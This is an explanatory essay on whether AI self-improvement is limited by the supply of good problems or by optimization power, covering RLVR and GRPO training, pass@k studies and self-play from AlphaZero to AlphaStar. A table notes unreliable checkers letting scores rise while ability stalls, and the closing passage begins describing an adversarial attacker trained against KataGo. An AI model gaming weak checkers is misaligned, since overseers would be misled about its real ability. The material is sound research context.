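# Is AI self-improvement limited by the supply of good problems or by optimization power?

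## The question and the parts of the self-improvement loop

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) means an AI system helps produce a better version of itself. It can train on the results of its own attempts at tasks, or do research used to build its successor. Either way, it needs a supply of problems, which are tasks within its reach that it has not yet mastered, each with some way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. It also needs optimization power, the capacity to find solutions to given problems, which comes from computing hardware ("compute"), learning algorithms and the model's own ability. There is a long-running, mostly implicit disagreement over which of these inputs runs short first.

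### The problem problem

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use a solitaire version of the board game Go to argue that the supply of problems is the limit. A lone player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones. A player who learns by trial and error eventually finds this solution and then has nothing left to learn. A faster computer or a better learning algorithm would only get the player there sooner.

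If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones block Black's expansion and the old solution stops working. The game has become Go, which people have studied for thousands of years without exhausting. The grid is the same size, but now whenever one player improves, the other faces a new problem.

From this, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind made the general claim that the environments an agent learns in limit how clever it can become. Researchers at the time trained agents in 3D simulations that people had to build. Leibo and colleagues compared this work to designing video games, and called the difficulty of scaling it up the "problem problem". They proposed to get around it with autocurricula, which are sequences of challenges that interacting learners create for one another, as the two Go players do. But they doubted that autocurricula alone would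 supply enough variety, because the challenges can start to repeat. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable.

Part of the claim follows from how Leibo and colleagues define intelligence, as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. Under that definition, a shortage of environments limits intelligence almost automatically. The solitaire board is also a very small problem. Problems like proving new theorems or designing a better AI system may take far longer to exhaust, if anyone ever exhausts them.

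### The older picture: intelligence is enough

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). His argument needs only one problem, the design of a better machine, and he assumes that work on this problem will keep producing improvements after each success.

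Yudkowsky's own writing supplied the notion of optimization power. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this into a number. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, and let *p* be the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome achieved. Then

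optimization power in bits = log₂(1/*p*).

If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the process scores 10 bits. If only one in a million is, it scores about 20 bits. The calculation requires a preference ordering over outcomes, so the score measures how well a process hits a given target. The question of problem supply concerns where that target comes from, which the score does not cover.

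Yudkowsky's argument for an intelligence explosion is that when an AI rewrites its own design, each improvement changes the system that makes the next one. Earlier processes had little of this feedback. Natural selection produced brains, but brains hardly changed how natural selection works, and humans developed science without redesigning their brains. As evidence that self-improvement would bring good returns, Yudkowsky points to human evolution, in which natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and each further gain in intelligence did not take exponentially more time.

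The same history can be read another way. Leibo and colleagues cite the theory that human intelligence grew mainly because our ancestors had to outwit one another, which became harder as they all got cleverer. If that is right, selection pressure stayed constant while the problems kept changing, and evolution had a source of new problems that an AI working alone would lack. We can't tell from either reading what will happen with machines.

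Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage quoted on the website Intelligence Explosion, that early self-improving programs have "a limited number of opportunities, which once used up are gone". He treated this as a sign of weakness and thought human programmers would have to make up for it until the AI was capable enough for one improvement to open the way to others. A crux between the two pictures is whether greater ability can bring more problems within reach than it uses up, as Yudkowsky thought it would, since this is impossible on the solitaire board however able the player is.

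The 2013 paper describes the possible returns on reinvested intelligence using a number from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, grows steadily if it is slightly above 1, and explodes if it is far above 1. The equivalent cases for AI differ in the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Yudkowsky's sketch of the case below 1, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves much less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of copies achieve only logarithmically more than one. The limit in this case is largely a shortage of good problems.

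The older picture is current again. In November, Willison (2026) reproduced a prediction that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself", meaning changes that get more out of the same hardware. Economists are more guarded. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that Good's explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input limits the loop. They roughly calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the figure so far at around 9%, and rising.

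### Four parts of the loop

Much AI self-improvement today uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the behaviour that earned reward. For a language model learning to program, one turn of the loop has four steps.

1. A proposer sets a problem, for instance "write a function that finds the shortest route between two towns", along with twenty test cases. The proposer can be a person, a simple program or another model. Papers also call it a conjecturer, challenger or teacher.
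2. A solver, the model in training, attempts the problem, usually several times. The share of attempts that succeed is its solve rate.
3. A checker, or verifier, marks each attempt. Here it runs the code on the test cases. In mathematics it might be a program that verifies proofs, and for an essay it might be another language model.
4. An update changes the solver's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.

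The changed solver then attempts the next problem. An RL environment is software in which a model can act on tasks and receive a score, and a curriculum is the choice and order of problems. In self-play, copies of a system, or one system in different roles, act as opponents or supply problems for each other. When two copies of a Go program play, each move sets the opponent a problem, and the rules of the game determine who won. With language models, one copy may write exercises for another.

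None of this counts as improvement without the third step. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and defines self-improvement as a system's participation in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator determines what "better" means. Nearly all the papers study limited-aim loops, where a system improves against an automatic signal and humans still audit the outcome. Very few study systems that can rewrite their own standard of success.

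The proposer limits the loop if good problems are scarce, while the solver and the update limit it if optimization power is scarce.

### Training problems and research problems

A training problem, such as the shortest-route exercise, is one that a model attempts so that an algorithm can use the result to update the model's weights. Models attempt a great many of these problems, and a computer can often mark an attempt quickly. A research problem is a question that people or AI systems investigate to advance a field. One example is why a certain model stops improving halfway through training. Finding an answer may take months, and experts may disagree about whether it is right.

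A company can run short of research problems without running short of training problems, or the reverse. It might have a million programming exercises but no promising idea about what to try next, or a full research agenda but no exercises hard enough for its newest model. The two supplies also affect each other, because finding a way to generate better exercises is itself a research problem.

At the research level, choosing the question seems to be the harder part to automate. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its position in May 2026, when Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its software and people still largely decided which problems mattered. The paper divides that remaining human role into choosing what deserves evaluation and then judging whether a line of research worked. Better checkers could help with the judging, but they can't choose what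 to evaluate because a checker needs a target, so even a stable and honest loop can keep working on a question that is no longer worth answering.

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion from training models. AI agents do well at lowering a single measure of error, but the best researchers have to make many methods work together across many measures at once. A model with better scores is often no more useful to the people who work with it. In terms of problem supply, the well-posed research problems (clearly stated, solvable, with a definite test of success) are narrow, and the valuable ones are badly posed. This is one reason Lambert expects roughly linear progress.

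### How to recognise a bottleneck

An input is a bottleneck if progress barely speeds up when only the other inputs increase. We can test for this by measuring an elasticity, the economists' term for the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the rest stay the same. Training has reached a plateau when doubling the compute spent on a fixed set of exercises brings almost no gain. The elasticity of progress with respect to compute is then close to zero, and something else is in short supply.

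Cunningham and colleagues give a simple case in which a bottleneck appears partway through. Suppose that building a model requires two processes, each using one unit of compute, and that AI improves only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use by a factor of ten lowers the total from 2 units to 1.1. Even cutting it to zero lowers the total only to 1, so efficiency can at most double. Early measurements would show rapid progress without revealing this ceiling.

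The possible answers make different predictions about training:

| What is scarce | More compute or a stronger solver, same problems | More good problems, same compute and solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems | An early plateau | Faster progress |
| Optimization power | Faster progress | Little change, since the solver cannot yet use them |
| Both, as complements | A small gain, then a plateau | A small gain, then a plateau |
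| Reliable checkers | Scores rise while real ability stalls | Little gain unless the new problems come with sound tests |

If the supply of good problems limits research, AI systems should speed up coding and experiments, but the rate of progress will depend on choosing research directions. If the limit is optimization power, progress should depend on compute and model ability, regardless of who chooses the questions.

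Evidence from AI companies seldom meets the test's conditions. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. This is a serious sign that optimization power matters, but it does not show that problems were plentiful, because nobody held their supply fixed.

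The inputs may also complement each other, so that each is worth little without the other, or one may substitute for the other. Cunningham and colleagues note this dispute about data. Some economists expect a lack of good data to hold AI back, while others find that most algorithmic improvements work by getting more out of existing data. If that finding also holds for training problems, optimization power can partly make up for a shortage of them.

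Self-improvement could also be limited by a lack of reliable marking, even if questions and attempts are both easy to produce. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that because models can now produce candidate improvements so easily, the bottleneck moves to deciding which ones to keep. Chen and colleagues found the same limit in every branch of the literature they surveyed. Strictly, a question that nobody can mark is not yet a problem, so a shortage of reliable marking can look like a shortage of problems. Researchers can tell the two apart by keeping the same questions and improving only the marking.

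Small experiments show that several parts of the loop can limit self-improvement at once. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) studies models that must learn from problems too hard for them to answer reliably. The method builds the answer to a hard problem from the model's own answers to its easier components. On three algorithmic tasks, this extended what the models could do, but weaker starting models gained less, and improvement broke down when the rules for combining answers were invalid. Filtering out bad answers restored progress but left some kinds of problem uncovered.

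## How a problem produces learning, and how a fixed set runs out

A training problem changes a model only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. As the model improves, the number of problems it always solves grows, so a fixed set gradually stops producing learning.

### The window of difficulty

Many language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each attempt earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and GRPO compares it with the rest of its group, the solver's other attempts at the same problem:

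advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7, so the update reinforces them, and the six wrong ones get about −0.6, so it discourages them. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, although the attempts used as much computing time as any others.

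How much a problem can teach therefore depends on its solve rate, *p*. The average reward is *p*. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average squared reward is also *p*, and

variance of the reward = *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate, is largest, at 0.25, when the solver succeeds half the time, and it falls to zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds. In the simplest case, where training adjusts only the log-odds of success, a small increase in the log-odds raises the solve rate by *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. GRPO's division by the standard deviation flattens this curve, but it is still zero at both ends.

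The chance that a group contains any signal at all is just as easy to work out. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them succeed with probability *p*^k and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, so

chance of a mixed group = 1 − *p*^k − (1 − *p*)^k.

| Attempts per problem | Solve rate 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.999 or 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
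| 16 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

With eight attempts, a problem with a solve rate of 0.99 takes about 13 times as much compute per mixed group as one at 0.5. This is why some self-improving systems reward a proposer for problems of intermediate difficulty. More attempts widen the range of solve rates that readily produce mixed groups (bottom row), so compute can partly replace well-chosen problems. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of attempts from 16 to 512, and the share of samples usable for training rose from 41% to 62%.

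### How a fixed set empties

If a solver makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems and gets each one right half the time, about 992 of the problems will produce a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers. Once the solve rate reaches 0.9, about 570 will, and at 0.99 only about 77. Real collections contain a range of difficulties, so harder problems start to produce mixed groups as easier ones stop. The set runs out when the solver has mastered every problem it can learn to solve.

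Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The model went through the set twenty times, and the share of problems it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Over the last fifteen passes, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but its accuracy on new problems stayed at around 72%.

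Still, getting five useful passes from a set instead of one delays the point at which it runs out. A single visit usually moves the solve rate only a little, so a problem can stay in the window for many visits. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They permanently dropped any problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of its attempts, because a problem that has become easy usually stays easy. This led to a higher final level of performance than sampling the whole set evenly.

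### Ceilings in the scaling curves

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how performance grows with compute. They tested the models on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the highest share the model can reach, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, doubling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain, while doubling compute from four to eight times C_mid takes the model only from 94% to 98%.

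The paper's best recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61 on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. A shortage of problems would produce this kind of early plateau, and the equation assumes a fixed set of training data.

It also assumes a fixed model, but the ceiling moved when Khatri and colleagues changed the solver or the algorithm and kept the same problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers also raised it. A much larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the smaller model's training compute. A plateau on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that problems have run short. Khatri and colleagues did not vary the number of problems, so we don't know how far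 a bigger collection would have raised the ceiling. The curves may also be less reliable in other settings. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that how well such curves predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

*BroRL* reports another case in which training got past a plateau without more problems. NVIDIA had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps, using a recipe called ProRL, until its mathematics score stalled at 61.7. When Liu and colleagues continued training with 16 attempts per problem, the score was 62.0 after another 134 hours. With 512 attempts per problem, it was 62.9 after 123 hours and 63.0 after 174. They concluded that the plateau came from too little exploration. The gains are small, and on a few benchmarks neither method helped consistently.

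### Problems the solver never gets right

At a ceiling of 0.61, a model still fails about four attempts in ten, so it has plenty left to learn, but GRPO can't use a problem that the model never gets right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. Every attempt in every group failed, so the model got no signal about how to improve.

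Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested ways to train a model on problems it never solves. Their puzzle gives the model a list of connections that form a star, with branches leading out from a centre, and the model must find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With three branches of three points each, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and every method they tried taught it the task. With ten branches of ten points, it never succeeded before training, and four methods failed. One was plain RL, and the other three were designed for situations where reward is rare. Of those three, one gave credit for individual steps, one rewarded progress under a second model's guidance, and one encouraged varied answers. Most of them still needed an occasional success to learn from.

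The model learned to solve the large stars, with no change to the algorithm, when half of the training set consisted of easier stars with five branches of five points. The choice of easier problems mattered a lot. When the easier stars had only two branches, the model learned to check only two branches before answering, and when their paths had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither habit helped on the large stars. A mixture of all the sizes worked, which is useful because it is often hard to know in advance which easier problems a model needs.

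This is good evidence that problem supply can be the limit. The hard problems were already available, and changes to the learning algorithm did not help until easier problems were added. However, a short program can generate star puzzles of any size, whereas it is much less clear how to write an easier version of an unsolved research problem that teaches the right habit.

The zero also comes partly from GRPO's formula. Chen, Zheng and colleagues used a different rule that gives every wrong attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. A group in which every attempt fails still produces an update, which makes those wrong answers less likely. The update can redirect the search, but it doesn't show the model what a right answer looks like.

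### Large gains from a single problem

The most striking evidence against a shortage of problems comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on one problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 36.7% with 7,500. Problems were not the bottleneck here, by the test of adding more of them while holding compute and the solver fixed.

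One of the problems that worked well was to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it, and usually went wrong only at the last step, the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gives 12.8, although the correct value is closer to 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts, so a group of eight attempts had a 41% chance of including both answers marked correct and answers marked incorrect. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, so about 52 groups per step would have provided a training signal.

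The model mastered its one problem within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand. Part of the reason may be that even at a solve rate of 0.99, about 10 of the 128 groups would still be mixed. Wang and colleagues found that the late gains depended largely on an entropy term, a part of the training objective that rewards varied output. Without it, scores improved little after about step 150.

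The model may not have learned much mathematics from the sail problem. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the entropy term, the MATH500 score still rose by 27 points. They attribute a large part of the gains from some problems, and from the full set, to the model learning the expected answer format. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 5 points from the sail problem and 2 from the full set. These results suggest that Qwen could already solve many of the test problems and that training made it do so more reliably. If so, one problem can be enough to draw out an existing ability, but we can infer little from this about how many problems a model needs to develop a new ability.

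### Does training add ability or only draw it out?

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, pass@1 should rise while pass@256 stays flat.

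Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original ("base") models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 hardest problems that a base model had solved on another benchmark, 24 of the problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

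They concluded that the base model limits what current RL can reach. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did expand the range of solvable problems. On this view, more problems would do little for self-improvement without a better base model or a better algorithm.

The ProRL project concluded the opposite in 2025, reporting that long training on a wide mix of tasks produced solution strategies that the base model lacked. Its successor, *BroRL*, showed that progress could continue past ProRL's plateau. But *BroRL* measured these gains in one-attempt scores, which don't show whether the original model could have found the same solutions with enough attempts.

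Results from 2026 explain much of the disagreement. The overtraining study by Chen and colleagues notes that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does narrow the range of solutions the model tries, so the model loses rare solutions to other problems. In the study, ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. But the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total number of solvable problems fell, which hid the gains.

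That tracking can't prove that the solutions were new, since a problem with a solve rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems it usually solved tended to push pass@256 down. The solver and algorithm were the same in both cases, so the choice of problems determined whether the range of solvable problems grew or shrank.

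The effect also depends on how well the base model already does the task. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues mostly found higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024 after training, as Yue and colleagues had. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics improved both measures and raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also compared solution methods on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used that method, and Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing methods can produce both the gains and the losses.

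Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for signs of new ability in a model's internal activity. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple detectors to find them from that activity. The detectors did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, which suggests that the model's internal representation of reasoning mistakes did not improve. They conclude that RL only helps the model produce its best reasoning first. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) did rise, from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take such high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but the rise fits a small expansion in its abilities just as well.

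Part of the dispute is about what "already there" means. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of the field, standard RL can't reach an output whose starting probability is exactly zero, but how much this matters depends on the model, the task and the length of training. Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in the strict sense nearly every solution is already there. But a solution that turns up once in a billion attempts is useless in practice, so training that makes it common has in effect added an ability. In the star puzzles, training on the intermediate problems did this by building habits that made a correct path through the large star likely enough to appear.

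A little outside help can have the same effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability. It then gave the model a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that edge, ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The method changed both the teaching and the selection of problems, so we can't say how much each contributed. A system improving entirely on its own would have no stronger teacher.

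Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, explain both sides of the dispute by how early training shapes later learning. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, showing it some digits far more often than others, before applying RL. Further training on the common digits reduced the range of images the network could get right in repeated attempts. Training on the rare digits increased it at first, but eventually the network began to forget the common digits and the gain disappeared. In language models, too, training on hard problems extended ability the most, although it raised average scores only modestly, while training on a mixture mainly improved performance on easy problems. The gains are visible on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget, but forgetting can hide them in mathematics, which base models already know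 well.

Almost all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading systems, and most used mathematics problems with known answers. In these settings, a model needs very few problems to become reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do, but to extend its abilities it needs problems at the edge of what it can do, and harder ones as it improves.

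## Self-play in games: an opponent as the source of problems

A learner that plays against a copy of itself always has an opponent of about the right strength. Equally strong players each win about half their games, which is the success rate at which a learner can learn the most from a problem. When the learner improves, so does the copy, so the win rate stays near one half without anyone choosing harder exercises. The rules of the game also determine the result of each game without error.

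### From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

TD-Gammon, an early program of this kind, was the first to play backgammon competitively with human experts, according to Leibo and colleagues. Go took much longer. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recounts that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

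AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop:

1. A neural network takes a board position and outputs **p**, a probability for each move, and *v*, a prediction of who will win.
2. Before each move, a search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It produces new move probabilities, **π**, which usually favour stronger moves than **p** does.
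3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. An update changes the network's weights to reduce

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + a penalty on large weights.

The first term pulls the prediction towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's moves towards the search's moves. The next search starts from a better network and finds better moves. Every position in every game becomes a training problem whose answer comes from the search and the final score.

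AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does, and after 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of the game. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had used human games in training and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

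In one of the paper's experiments, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same stored set of self-play games. This comes close to a proper test for a bottleneck, because only the learner changed while the problems stayed fixed. A newer network design raised the program's Elo rating by more than 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more. Both gains are very large, since a 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

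*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied nearly the same method to three games. It compared the resulting program, AlphaZero, with the strongest existing programs.

| | Chess | Shogi (Japanese chess) | Go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
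| Time to overtake a champion program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |

In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Self-play generates problems without human effort, but it requires compute, and AlphaZero used most of its chips to generate them.

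### How strength grows with compute in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength varies with compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had them play one another.

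Between the level of random play and the level of perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. The standard formula for a player with a lead of *d* points is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Doubling a player's compute adds about 150 points, which gives it a 70% chance of winning. Jones describes this as roughly two games in three and notes that a much simpler contest gives almost the same odds. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins exactly two-thirds of the time. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that more compute gives a player a larger pool of strategies to pick from. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results by Neumann and Gros for Connect Four and Pentago.

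We should expect smooth gains like these when problems are plentiful and optimization power is the limit. But the gains stop at perfect play, which a model on the 9×9 board reached in just under three hours on a single graphics card. Further compute is then useless, as it was in the solitaire version of Go, unless the board is made larger. Each step up in board size widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 Elo points and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, the compute needed grew by a factor of about 118,000. The size of the game limits how much a program can learn from self-play, but in a game as large as Go, no program is known to have come near that limit.

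### When self-play goes round in circles

A learner can keep beating its latest opponent without getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always beats its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and then back to rock, where it started. Leibo and colleagues point out that forgetting can cause the same cycling in richer games, because a learner that forgets how to beat an old strategy may later face it as if it were new. They say that successful self-play programs generally train against a large and varied set of past versions as well as the latest one.

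AlphaGo Zero showed no such cycling during training. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a possible explanation. It describes the strategies in a game as forming a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The shape is very wide in the middle. It narrows at the upper end, where only a few excellent strategies remain, and at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything.

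Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has enormous cycles by constructing one. Each strategy first encodes its own identity number in the stones it places on one half of the board. It then reads its opponent's number, looks up in a fixed table which of them is supposed to win, and plays accordingly, sometimes by resigning. The stones on half a board can carry about 1,000 bits, so there are at least 2^1000 such strategies, and the table can arrange them in a single cycle. No serious player would use these strategies, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but doesn't show that they disappear among strong players.

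The evidence for that part is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games and found the spinning-top shape in all the real games they tried, although they used a 3×3 board for Go. They also simulated learners that always had to beat a stored population of earlier strategies. With a small population, the learner kept cycling through the same strategies, but above a critical size it reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. A program that uses good search or human examples to start high up the spinning top should need fewer opponents.

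StarCraft II, a video game of economic planning and real-time combat, needed many opponents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained DeepMind's program AlphaStar against a league of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained against themselves and past players, and more often against those that beat them. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The training program periodically reset the exploiters so that they would look for different weaknesses. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

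The league solved only part of the supply problem. A StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to use them well. Human games supplied variety that would have been hard to find through self-play. AlphaStar began by imitating these games, which alone put it above 84% of players, and later training kept steering it towards human strategies.

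An experiment at OpenAI found variety without human examples. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing walls, movable boxes and ramps. Nobody rewarded the agents for using the objects, but over hundreds of millions of games the teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
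2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders locked the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters, which the researchers had not known was possible.
6. The hiders locked the boxes as well.

Each solution created the next problem, but the simulated world limited how long this could continue. Once the hiders had locked everything useful, the seekers had little left to try.

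### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A league is designed to find weaknesses. Ordinary self-play finds them only if the learner happens to exploit them against itself, and in Go it missed a large one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through self-play (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's moves as training data. The attacker could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

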